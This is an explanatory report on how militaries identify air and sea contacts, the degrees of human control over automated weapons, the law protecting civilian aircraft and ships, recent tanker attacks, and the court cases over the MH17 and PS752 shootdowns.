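# Keeping autonomous military systems from challenging or attacking civilian aircraft and ships

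## How a military system decides what a contact is and what to do about it

Military systems that watch, patrol or defend the air and sea operate among civilian aircraft and ships. A warship in a strait has airliners overhead and tankers and fishing boats around it, and a missile battery defending a city may stand under the approach to the city's airport. Crews and computers sort what their sensors detect into classes such as friendly, civilian, hostile and unknown, and they sometimes get it wrong. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes misclassified Iran Air Flight 655 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Human crews have made most of these decisions so far. But since the 1980s some warships and missile batteries have had an automatic mode in which the computer can fire as well as classify contacts, and several forces now send uncrewed armed boats into combat.

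A contact is any aircraft or vessel that a sensor has detected, whether or not anyone knows what it is yet. Identification means assigning the contact to one of the classes above. A civilian contact is one that is not a lawful military target, regardless of how the system classifies it.

### One airliner, five steps

Suppose an airliner takes off from a coastal airport while a warship lies 50 nautical miles offshore, directly under its route. If the airliner averages 300 knots in the climb, it covers five nautical miles a minute and passes over the ship ten minutes after take-off. If the ship's captain wants to reserve the last 15 miles for a missile's flight and a second shot, the crew has seven minutes to identify the aircraft. These numbers are rounded for illustration, but the time available in a real case would also be measured in minutes.

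Military manuals divide an encounter with a contact into stages. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US specification for combat-system manuals, lists detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation, and engagement, which means using a weapon against the contact. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the military calls the whole sequence "detect-to-engage" or the "kill chain". These stages are meant to help a crew hit a hostile contact. Sparing a civilian one takes two more steps: keeping military systems and civilian traffic apart before detection, and challenging the contact before firing.

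Planners use published air routes, flight schedules, shipping lanes and the ship's orders to try to keep military activity and other traffic from being in the same place at the same time, which militaries call deconfliction. If they can, they give the ship a position clear of the route. Otherwise, they tell its crew what traffic to expect, such as a flight that leaves a certain airport at 10:05 and climbs out along a certain line. The ship in the example is under the route, so its crew has only this expectation, and a flight that departs twenty minutes late gives them a reason to be suspicious.

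In detection and tracking, the system turns radar echoes into a record of each contact. Radar sends out radio pulses and times their return, which gives a contact's distance, direction and, on many warships, height, but not its identity. The pulses travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a radar 50 feet above the water cannot pick up the airliner at 50 miles until it has climbed to about 1,100 feet. The radar therefore misses the take-off, and the airliner first appears on the screen as a new contact, low, close to the coast and heading out to sea.

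From then on the system keeps a track, a record of the contact's position, course, speed and identity over time. Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, does this automatically and can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). It merges data from several sensors into a single track file, according to Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the navy's ships. Identification then relies on that track, including any mistakes in it. If the computer merges two aircraft into one track, or swaps their track numbers, whatever the crew learns about one will be attributed to the other.

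Identification takes in the track and any other evidence about the contact, and passes on a label. Apart from radar, four devices matter most:

- IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is a coded radio question that only equipped friendly aircraft and ships can answer correctly.
- A civil transponder is the device on a civilian aircraft that answers radar with a code and an altitude. A warship's equipment can trigger it just as an airport's can.
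- ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast) is an aircraft's own regular broadcast of its identity, position and speed.
- AIS, the automatic identification system, is the counterpart at sea, a ship's regular broadcast of its identity, position and course. Large merchant ships have to carry it, and many small fishing boats do not.

No single source of identification is conclusive. A correct IFF reply is good evidence that a contact is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence that it is hostile, because airliners do not carry the military codes and military sets break down. In the weeks before a US cruiser shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024, the strike group's IFF equipment repeatedly malfunctioned and its data link regularly went down, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Pilots and captains can switch off their civilian broadcasts,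 and anyone with the right transmitter can imitate them.

If the label is still "unknown", the crew can challenge the contact by demanding that it identify itself, change course or stop. They can do this by radio, with signals, by sending a fighter to intercept it, or with warning shots. The contact's reply, turn or lack of response then informs the next decision. A lack of response is hard to interpret. An airliner's pilots may be talking to air traffic control on another frequency, or may hear a call to an "unidentified aircraft" and not realise that it is meant for them. An uncrewed contact may have no way to reply.

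The decision to engage comes last. It depends on the label, the contact's behaviour, any reply, the time left, and the rules of engagement (ROE), which are a commander's orders on when, where, against whom and how force may be used. The two usual grounds for force in self-defence are a hostile act, meaning an attack, and hostile intent, meaning signs that an attack is imminent. The airliner has not attacked anyone, so only hostile intent could justify firing on it, and the crew has to infer intent from signs such as a course straight towards the ship and no answer on the radio. An airliner shows both signs if its route passes over the ship and its pilots are too busy to answer.

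In practice the steps repeat. A crew can look or call again, and a decision not to fire yet usually sends the contact back to identification. The weakness is that each step tends to pass on its conclusion without showing how uncertain it is. An officer who reads "hostile" on a display cannot tell from that word whether it is based on a lot of evidence or on one unanswered IFF signal.

### Who makes the decision

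A person or a machine can take the final step, and there are three basic arrangements. These are somewhat simplified, since the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026).

In the most familiar arrangement, a machine gives advice and a human decides. Small-drone warfare in Ukraine still mostly works this way. A typical strike by either side takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The Ukrainian side also uses a program named Delta, which combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and civilian reports into one picture and helps tell friend from foe. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) records the common objection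 that such decision-support software encourages automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever the machine recommends. The objection is strongest when time is short, because a commander with thirty seconds and a recommendation on the screen formally makes the decision but may do little more than agree.

Alternatively, the machine may fire on its own while a human supervises it. Work's examples are Aegis and the army's Patriot missile system, both of which have an automatic mode for raids too large for operators to handle one target at a time. Operators can override this mode and quickly return either system to human control. Work thinks this is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace, and the same applies to airliners. The choice between human approval and human supervision is often just a setting. According to the naval training text *Phalanx Close-in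 Weapon System (CIWS)*, the Ship Self-Defense System either shows operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. On Aegis, operators write "doctrine statements" beforehand, which set the conditions under which the system acts on a target automatically. The human judgement that matters for an airliner may therefore have been made hours before it took off, when somebody entered a speed and an altitude into a doctrine statement.

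Finally, a machine can select and engage targets on its own. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-seabed mine that listened for Soviet submarines and, in wartime, would have released a torpedo at one without human approval. Work judges the risk of a wrong engagement to have been extremely low because civilians do not travel underwater, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Two of those three reasons are about separation. The mine did not need to be good at distinguishing civilians from enemies, because no civilians came near the kind of target it was looking for. Work contrasts it with LOCAAS, a small missile that would have searched an area of land for rocket launchers. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew wider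 or longer. The sky in front of the warship is much more like the LOCAAS case than the CAPTOR one.

CSIS considers Russia's V2U attack drone the current weapon closest to this arrangement. It calls the drone fully autonomous but also says that nobody has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy. Both claims can be true only if people still do part of the job, such as planning the mission, while the drone finds and attacks its target. The V2U is therefore only a probable example.

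Uncrewed boats are easy to misplace in this scheme because a boat can steer itself to a target that a planner picked. In July 2026, three 24-foot US Corsair boats struck a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) reported that this was the first American use of sea drones in combat. A Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision, but that describes only how it steers. Ukraine's uncrewed boats bear most directly on airliners. Kyiv has fitted some of them with anti-aircraft weapons and claims to have shot down Russian aircraft and helicopters with them, according to Ynet's *US deploys autonomous ‘suicide boats’ in combat for first time*. For an airliner passing overhead, it matters a great deal whether a remote operator or the boat's own software would decide to fire, and nobody can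 tell which from the boat's appearance.

Official terms do not match these three arrangements neatly. Under the US definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from a person. That covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the categories. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found no internationally agreed definition as of March 2026. In a November draft, Lundgren and Wood report that a UN expert group has now agreed on a definition, limited to lethal systems, which they think is far too broad.

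US policy allows all three. The Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve or even watch each shot. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt if they target objects, not people, and defend either crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks or uncrewed vessels on deployment. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days.

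The trend is towards systems that act on their own while humans supervise. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. A chapter on the future envisages AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and allows that future wars may require complete autonomy. Asked about the passage, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

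### Two harms, and a limit on what identification can do

The chain can hurt a civilian contact in two ways, the first of which is a wrong challenge. A pilot who obeys a warship's order to turn may leave the course that air traffic controllers assigned and head towards other traffic. A tanker that alters course in a narrow channel can run aground, and a frightened fishing crew may flee, which looks more suspicious than staying put. The US directive offers little help here because it does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a patrol boat that hails fishing vessels autonomously.

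The other harm is a wrong engagement, the use of force against a contact that was not a lawful or intended target. It usually destroys the craft and cannot be undone, which is a good reason to challenge early and fire late. But crews also face real attacks, and a crew that waits for certainty will eventually fire too late. By December 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy units more than 200 times since the Hamas attacks of October 2023, according to the investigation that Air Force Times describes.

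Better identification can reduce errors, in which the people or software behind a weapon mistake the contact for something else. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification, mostly through human mistakes, accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, though a land war is an imperfect guide to the air and sea. Errors do not come only from poor sensors. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the investigation into the jet that the cruiser shot down in 2024 listed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when a decision looks wrong).

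A better classifier will not protect ships from deliberate attack, including attack by an autonomous weapon whose owner has set it to hit every vessel in an area. Iran and the Houthis have used one-way naval drones to threaten shipping, according to Anadolu Agency's *US sea drones enter combat*. A ship's AIS broadcast can help such an attacker because it gives the ship's name and position. Mines are a less clear case, because whoever mines a shipping route has not mistaken a tanker for a warship but may not care which of them hits a mine. Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards have announced explosions that they linked to ships hitting mines on routes Tehran had forbidden. A better classifier will not prevent this either, but escorts, mine clearance and pressure on the attacker may protect ships.

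## What the law requires near civilian aircraft and ships

A crew with an unidentified contact on its screen has two bodies of law to follow. The peacetime rules for aircraft come mostly from the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention. Once states are fighting, the law of armed conflict also applies, and it allows some attacks that would be illegal in peacetime. Whether a contact counts as civilian is partly a legal question, because some tankers and, in rare cases, an airliner can be lawful targets even when the crew has identified them correctly.

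### The Chicago Convention

The Chicago Convention mainly covers civil aircraft and exempts "state aircraft", which include military, customs and police aircraft, from most of its rules. But under Article 3(d), states promise to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue regulations for their state aircraft. A military pilot over the high seas may therefore ignore air traffic control, as long as the military keeps the aircraft clear of other traffic.

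The drafters did not define due regard, and strictly speaking Article 3(d) binds the officials who write the regulations, not the pilot. Maluf-Mas, writing in the *American University International Law Review*, describes how differently countries interpret the duty. The United States thinks that a crew on a sensitive mission can meet it on its own, for example by flying in clear weather or using radar. Russia wants more than this. After two Russian fighters intercepted a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and the drone crashed, Moscow complained that the drone had been flying with its transponder off in an area Russia had reserved for military operations. China objects to foreign intelligence flights anywhere within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Maluf-Mas wants the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to set one standard for transponders,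 contact with controllers and minimum distances. A single standard would help airliners, but governments would have to accept it voluntarily for their military aircraft, and a reconnaissance crew has obvious reasons not to broadcast its position.

States adopted Article 3 bis of the Convention on International Civil Aviation in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. It requires every state to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and to avoid endangering the people on board when it intercepts one. In the *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, the states said they wanted to "reaffirm" this principle, which suggests they thought it was already law.

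However, Article 3 bis leaves states' rights under the UN Charter intact, including the right of self-defence against an armed attack. If hijackers are flying an airliner at a city, the state below can at least argue that it may shoot the airliner down. Self-defence is harder to argue when a ship's crew fires at an airliner that it sincerely mistakes for an attacking fighter, because nobody has attacked the ship. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, called the necessity test for self-defence "strict and objective" and left states no "measure of discretion". Taken literally, this means that the crew's sincerity does not help its government. Navies tend to ask instead what a reasonable commander would have believed, and the ICJ has never ruled on a case in which a crew mistook an airliner for an attacker.

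Under Article 8, pilotless aircraft need special permission to enter another state's airspace, and in regions open to civil aircraft each state must have them "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". The 1944 text does not specify who or what must control them. A government could argue that reliable collision-avoidance software is enough, or that a remote pilot must be able to step in. Article 8 also probably does not cover military drones, since the convention exempts state aircraft, and governments usually rely on due regard for those. In March 2026 ICAO's governing Council condemned Iran for its missile and drone attacks on Gulf states and Jordan. PortCalls' *ICAO condemns Iran for violating Gulf states' airspace* reports that the breach was of Article 1, which gives each state sovereignty over its airspace. The Council also deplored the danger to air corridors, according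 to *ICAO Council recognises Iranian attacks as unlawful acts* (2026), a report by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. Sovereignty is poorly suited to protecting airliners because it does not apply over the high seas.

The largest gap is Article 89, under which the convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states concerned "in case of war", whether they are fighting or neutral. A state that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council gets the same freedom. Russia calls this a "military exclusion clause", as Pezzano (2026) explains in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?* Russia argues that the convention, including Article 3 bis, does not apply to what states do in armed conflict. On that view, the Council had no power to judge Russia over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

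The Council disagreed, reasoning that a state does not violate Article 3 bis if its use of force complies with the UN Charter or its military operations comply with the law of armed conflict. This implies that a state whose forces break the law of armed conflict can violate Article 3 bis even during a war.

Pezzano goes further, arguing that an aggressor cannot rely on Article 89 at all. His main support is a draft rule of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, under which a state that starts a war of aggression may not suspend a treaty to its own benefit because of that war. He admits that this would be hard to use in the MH17 case, because there is no authoritative finding on who was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. His argument also restrains only the aggressor, and a nervous missile crew defending its own country is just as dangerous to an airliner. The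 Council's reasoning protects passengers from both sides, but how much it protects them depends on what the law of armed conflict requires.

### Targets and doubt in armed conflict

The main modern treaty on choosing targets is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Its basic rule, called distinction, is that forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tanker refuelling warships meets both conditions, while one carrying heating oil to a neutral port meets neither.

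Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If doubt remains, Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52 requires them to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not in military use.

These rules were written mainly for people and objects on land. Under Article 49, this part of the protocol does not otherwise affect the existing rules for combat at sea and in the air. For such combat, Article 57 separately sets a looser standard, requiring "all reasonable precautions". So a missile crew that fires at an airliner over water has to look beyond the treaty for the presumption and rely on customary law, meaning rules that bind states because they generally follow them as law, and on expert manuals that restate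 this custom.

Several states dispute the presumption or have narrowed it:

- The United States never ratified the protocol, and for years the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The argument was that it could demand more certainty than war allows, and could encourage defenders to mix military objects with civilian ones. In July 2023 the Pentagon rewrote the passage. Commanders must now presume that people and objects have protection unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives.
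- Israel, also not a party, holds that the presumption applies only if the commander has significant doubt, and that a slight possibility of error is not enough.
- Britain ratified the protocol but declared that the rule on persons applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the information, and does not override the duty to protect his own troops. France made a similar declaration about troop safety.

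Iran and Turkey have not ratified the protocol either. Russia and Ukraine have.

The disagreement is about how much doubt is enough to rule out an attack. If a commander thinks there is a one in five chance that a contact is an airliner, most people would call that doubt significant. At one in a hundred, the British and Israeli wording would probably allow an attack, while a literal reading of the protocol might not. None of these texts specifies a threshold. Human crews have managed without one, but a programmer who writes a rule for a machine has to choose one, even if only implicitly.

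### How airliners and merchant ships lose protection

Four expert manuals detail the rules for sea and air. They are not treaties, but navies and courts consult them. The oldest, the *San Remo Manual* (1994), covers armed conflict at sea and exempts civil airliners from attack as long as they are used in their normal role and do not intentionally hamper military forces. An airliner that breaks these conditions may be attacked only if the attacker cannot divert it to an airfield for inspection or control it in any other way, its misconduct is grave enough to make it a military objective, and the expected deaths are not out of proportion to the military advantage.

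The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009) explicitly extends the presumption in doubt to airliners. It says that airliners should avoid a declared no-fly zone but do not lose protection merely by entering one. An airliner that is off its route, silent on the radio and heading for a warship is therefore not a lawful target on those facts alone, though one carrying troops into battle might be.

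Merchant ships lose protection more easily, and much depends on whether they are enemy or neutral, for which the flag is the starting point. Under the San Remo rules, a warring state may attack a neutral merchant ship if the ship:

- carries contraband (goods bound for the enemy that are useful in war) or runs a blockade, and clearly refuses to stop after a warning or resists a search;
- commits acts of war for the enemy, such as laying mines;
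- serves the enemy's forces as a supply ship or helps their intelligence gathering;
- sails in convoy with enemy warships or military aircraft;
- otherwise contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, for example by carrying military materials.

An attacker relying on that last ground must first get the crew to safety if it can, and should give a warning if circumstances permit. Under the convoy rule, a neutral tanker that accepts an American escort through the Strait of Hormuz while the United States is at war with Iran is safer in practice, but gives Iran a new legal ground for attacking it.

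The *Newport Manual* (2023), on naval warfare, covers much of the same conduct. The *Oslo Manual* (2020) covers newer subjects and applies the same general rules on distinction and precautions to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon, so using an autonomous weapon does not make a ship lose protection sooner.

The most important dispute is whether exports that pay for an enemy's war are military objectives. The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, and these exports are its usual example. Most of the experts behind the air and missile manual rejected this view because they thought the link between oil revenue and military action was too remote. If the American view is right, nearly every tanker carrying an oil-exporting enemy's crude is a potential target.

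### The tankers MKD Vyom and Altura

On 2 March 2026, two days after Israel and the United States began bombing Iran, a drone boat hit the tanker MKD Vyom 52 nautical miles off Muscat. The explosion set fire to the engine room and killed an Indian crew member, according to NDTV's *Indian National Killed In Oman As Oil Tanker Hit Off Muscat Coast*. The other 21 people aboard left the tanker on a passing Panamanian ship. The Marshall Islands-flagged tanker was carrying about 59,000 tonnes of cargo. It was sailing from the Netherlands to Ras Tanura in Saudi Arabia, according to The Insider's *Морской беспилотник атаковал нефтяной танкер в Оманском заливе, погиб моряк*.

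Iran is the obvious suspect. It had been threatening ships that approached the Strait of Hormuz and, according to Associated Press' *Oil tanker attacked by drone in Gulf of Oman* (2026), "is believed to have launched multiple attacks". But neither this report nor Oman's statement named it as the attacker. If Iran was responsible, its best argument would be about the cargo, which may have been refined fuel. The Insider calls it crude oil, but that would be an odd thing to ship from the Netherlands to Saudi Arabia. Fuel meant for American forces in the region, or for Saudi forces fighting alongside them, could count as contraband or even as military material. Iran could add that the Marshall Islands leaves its defence to the United States by treaty and so is not really neutral.

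Neither point is persuasive. A warring state may stop, search and seize a ship for carrying contraband, but may attack it on that ground only if it refuses or resists. The reports do not mention an order to stop, a convoy or a military customer for the cargo. A general threat to everyone approaching a strait is not an order to a particular ship, and ships do not become lawful targets by entering waters that one side has forbidden. Without evidence of military use, the MKD Vyom was a civilian ship and the attack was unlawful, whoever carried it out.

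It is unclear how many times the ship was attacked. Reuters reported a hit on 1 March, after which the British maritime security centre said that the fire was out and the plan was for the tanker to sail on. The Insider infers that there may have been a second attack the next day, which would make a mistake much harder to believe, but the reports could also describe one attack at different stages.

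The Altura is a closer case. The tanker was carrying about 140,000 tonnes of oil from Novorossiysk in Russia to India when a suspected drone boat hit it north of the Bosphorus early on 26 March 2026. All 27 crew members were unharmed. Associated Press' *Naval drone strike damages Turkish-operated tanker in Black Sea, crew safe* (2026) reports that Turkey's transport minister called it a deliberate attack, aimed particularly at the engine room. The European Union had sanctioned the ship in October 2025 as part of the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil.

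The case for treating the Altura as a lawful target rests on the American view that targets may include objects that sustain a war. Russia pays for its war partly with oil, the Altura was moving a large amount of it, and an attacker who aims for the engine room is trying to stop the ship, not kill the crew. Anyone who rejects the American view will reject this argument.

Even if one accepts that view, contraband is cargo on its way to the enemy, and this oil was leaving. The traditional way to stop an enemy's exports on neutral ships is a blockade, which a state must declare and enforce, and the reports on the Altura mention none. EU sanctions restrict trade but do not change which ships may lawfully be attacked. The ship was probably not resisting a search either. Tracking data in Schuler (2026), *Ukraine USV Strike Leaves Laden Russian Tanker Adrift Near Bosphorus*, show it adrift from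 15:50 UTC on 25 March, about five hours before the strike if "just after midnight" means Turkish time. On most readings of the law, then, the Altura was not a lawful target either, though a government could credibly argue that it was, which is hard to imagine for the MKD Vyom.

Three facts about the Altura remain unsettled:

- **The attacker.** Schuler's headline blames Ukraine, but the article calls the drone boat only "suspected", and the minister accused nobody. Turkey had condemned Ukrainian drone attacks on two other shadow-fleet tankers in November 2025, so suspicion is reasonable. In July 2026 the Turkish agency DHA still described the attack as alleged, in *İDA saldırısında hasar alan petrol tankeri, 4 ay sonra İstanbul Boğazı'ndan geçti*.
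- **The flag.** Associated Press calls the tanker Turkish-flagged and DHA gives Sierra Leone. Both states are neutral, so the test is the same, but the flag determines which government can complain on the ship's behalf.
- **The position.** Schuler puts the ship about 12 nautical miles from the Bosphorus, Associated Press 14, and Ship & Bunker's *Drone Attack Hits Suezmax Tanker in Turkish Waters* 15 miles. Turkey's territorial sea in the Black Sea ends 12 nautical miles out. Warring states may not fight in neutral territorial waters at all, so at 11 miles the attack would have violated Turkey's neutrality whatever the ship was carrying.

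Attacks on tankers have continued since. In October 2026, an attack at an anchorage off Oman left two Indian seafarers missing (Subash, 2026, *Two Indian seafarers reported missing following drone strike*).

### Whether an uncrewed boat is a warship

If the reports are right, both attackers used boats without a crew, and lawyers disagree about the legal status of such boats. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, carries their markings, has a commissioned officer in command and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Supporters of warship status for uncrewed boats reply that the definition doesn't require the crew to be on board. The definition exists so that an officer answers for what the ship does, and an officer ashore with a control link can do that too. That argument weakens as the boat becomes more autonomous, because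 eventually there is a responsible officer but nobody who could be called a crew.

A second possibility is that the boat is a government vessel but not a warship, or legally part of the ship that launched it. The third is that it is just a weapon, like a torpedo. That description fits a boat that blows itself up, such as the US Corsairs that hit Bandar Abbas in July 2026. It fits Ukraine's anti-aircraft boats less well, because they can fire without destroying themselves.

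Whether an uncrewed boat is a warship matters in practice for three reasons. First, only warships and military aircraft may stop and search neutral merchant ships in wartime. If the boat is not a warship, a tanker's captain can argue that its order to stop has no legal force and that the tanker keeps its protection even if it ignores the order. The boat also has nobody aboard to inspect the cargo or take the crew off. Submarine commanders once had a similar problem because they had no room for a merchant ship's crew, but the Nuremberg tribunal held that a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship go. The same reasoning should apply to the owner of an attack boat, except when the merchant ship has already lost protection in a way that permits immediate attack.

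Warships and government vessels on non-commercial service also have immunity, which means other states may not board or seize them in peacetime. In 2022 Iranian forces twice took hold of small American surveillance drones at sea, called them a hazard to navigation, and released them after US warships arrived. The US Navy regards such craft as immune whether or not they count as warships, because it considers them government vessels on non-commercial service.

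In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ left open the possibility that the mining of a single military vessel could justify a state in using force in self-defence. The judges had a crewed ship in mind. If uncrewed boats count equally, a state could claim the right to fire missiles in response to the loss of an empty boat. The same question arises on a smaller scale in an uncrewed patrol boat's rules on using force, because it is hard to justify killing a fishing crew for coming too close to a boat with nobody on board.

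### MH17 and PS752 before the courts

On 12 May 2025 ICAO's Council voted that Russia had breached Article 3 bis by shooting down MH17. ICAO said the claims by Australia and the Netherlands were "well founded in fact and in law", and the UK Government's *MH17* describes the vote as a "clear majority". This was the first time the Council had decided a dispute between states on its merits. Russia had walked out of the proceedings in June 2024, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025).

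The Council issued its reasons on 30 June 2025, and Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September. Under Article 86 of the convention, such an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court rules, so Russia gains time even if it loses. In March 2026, Pezzano still treated the case as undecided.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result by another route on 9 July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. The judges thought that whoever fired had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They did not need to decide whether that person was a Russian soldier or a separatist, because they held Russia responsible for both. The mistake did not excuse Russia, which had violated the right to life by failing to take adequate steps to make sure that the crew verified its targets. This is probably the most useful of the rulings for people who design air defences,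 because it finds fault with the preparation as well as the firing. A Dutch criminal court had also convicted three men of murder in 2022. Their likely belief that the target was military did not help them, because they had no legal right to fight.

Judgments against a state can be hard to enforce. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, and Russia has passed a law against carrying out later judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Settlements have sometimes served families better. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims of Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability, and the ICJ never ruled on the case.

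No court has yet ruled on whether Iran broke international law when its air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing Iran in two separate sets of proceedings, and both are stuck on jurisdiction:

- **The ICJ case.** The four states filed their *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023) under the Montreal Convention of 1971, which deals with intentional crimes against civil aircraft. Iran objected in January 2025 that the court has no jurisdiction, which suspended the merits, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, a campaign site's record of the litigation.
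- **The ICAO case.** The states brought a claim under Article 3 bis in January 2024. On 17 March 2025 the Council decided that it could hear the claim, which some coverage took for a finding of guilt. Iran appealed to the ICJ a month later, describing the dispute as one about an "erroneous shooting down", according to the International Court of Justice (2025), and the Council's proceedings are on hold until the court answers.

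The four states filed their written reply to Iran's appeal on 27 March 2026, the latest step in either case on PS752 Justice's timeline. The families have had more success with the rules on investigations. ICAO's Council has adopted an amendment, effective November 2028, on conflicts of interest in accident investigations.

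## Keeping military activity and civilian traffic apart

A missile crew cannot mistake an airliner for an attacker if no airliner is in range. Keeping them apart is mostly administrative work. Military planners say where and when they will fire, and civil authorities move the traffic. Much of the guidance on how to do this dates from after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, when ICAO's safety recommendations led to its *Manual Concerning Safety Measures Relating to Military Activities* (1990). The manual is only advisory, but it expands on rules in Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention (now paragraphs 2.18 and 2.19) that require air traffic authorities and militaries to cooperate and to coordinate anything that could endanger civil aircraft.

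### How a navy gets airspace for a missile firing

Suppose a navy wants to fire missiles over international waters for three days. States have divided the world's airspace into flight information regions, and one state provides air traffic services in each, even over the high seas. The navy's planners write to the air traffic authority of the state serving the region where the firing will take place. They give the area, heights, dates and times, any special safety measures, and a way to contact the ships. ICAO wants them to send this information even if the two governments are on bad terms, through another state or an ICAO regional office if necessary.

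The two sides then negotiate, looking for a time and place that does not close an established route or delay scheduled flights, and for the smallest block of airspace that will do. If they can, they agree on a height above which airliners may fly as normal. Near an airport, aircraft have to climb and descend through the dangerous heights, so the navy may have to pause its firing to let them through.

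A state can prohibit or restrict flights over its own territory. No state has that power over the high seas, so a state can only declare a danger area there, which warns pilots but does not forbid them to enter. Airlines have good reason to stay out, but a foreign military aircraft may fly through.

The air traffic authority, not the navy, starts the process of issuing a NOTAM, a notice to pilots. Pilots should get at least seven days' warning of a temporary restriction. For big exercises, ICAO recommends issuing the notice 42 days ahead so that it reaches airlines 28 days ahead. If negotiations with the military fail, the authority should publish the warning anyway, route traffic around the area, and complain to the military separately.

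During the firing, the officer in charge should have a direct voice line to the air traffic controllers. The ship reports when it starts, pauses and finishes. The controllers can ask it to stop if an airliner strays into the area, but the manual does not give any civilian the power to order a ceasefire, so the decision stays with the military. Annex 11 requires direct lines for permanent military units, but the manual only recommends them for temporary and mobile ones, such as a ship or a truck-mounted missile battery, which are the most likely to operate somewhere new.

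A hotline between military and civilian controllers also has to work. In May 2025, two army helicopters forced an airliner to abandon its landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington. It emerged afterwards that the hotline between the airport's tower and the Pentagon's helipad had not worked for years, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026).

If airliners keep flying through the area, the military unit needs each flight's number, aircraft type, route, height, transponder code and expected times. The manual warns that the departure time in a timetable or flight plan is when the aircraft leaves the terminal, not when it takes off, so a punctual flight can look late to a military crew that reads it as the takeoff time.

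ICAO's *Manual on Civil-Military Cooperation in Air Traffic Management* (Doc 10088, 2021) encourages states to share airspace flexibly instead of reserving blocks of it permanently. Governments set the policy, civil and military staff allocate the airspace a day or so ahead, and controllers hand it back and forth in real time. This leaves less airspace unused, but the boundaries can change within hours. An autonomous air-defence system would need to receive those changes as they happen, because a map loaded in the morning may be out of date by noon.

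The arrangements at sea are looser. A coastal state can temporarily suspend foreign ships' passage through parts of its territorial sea for a weapons exercise. Beyond its territorial sea, it can only warn them. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, divides the oceans into areas whose coordinators broadcast navigational warnings. The agency asks for at least five days' notice of naval exercises and missile firings. Small fishing boats may not receive these broadcasts. There is also no equivalent of air traffic control on the open sea, so the firing ship's own crew usually has to check that the range is clear.

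### Flying with due regard

Military aircraft often cannot follow the civil rules. Carrier jets do not fly between airports along published routes, and reconnaissance crews do not want to file flight plans. These aircraft instead fly with due regard for the safety of civil aircraft, a duty under Article 3(d) of the Chicago Convention that states interpret very differently.

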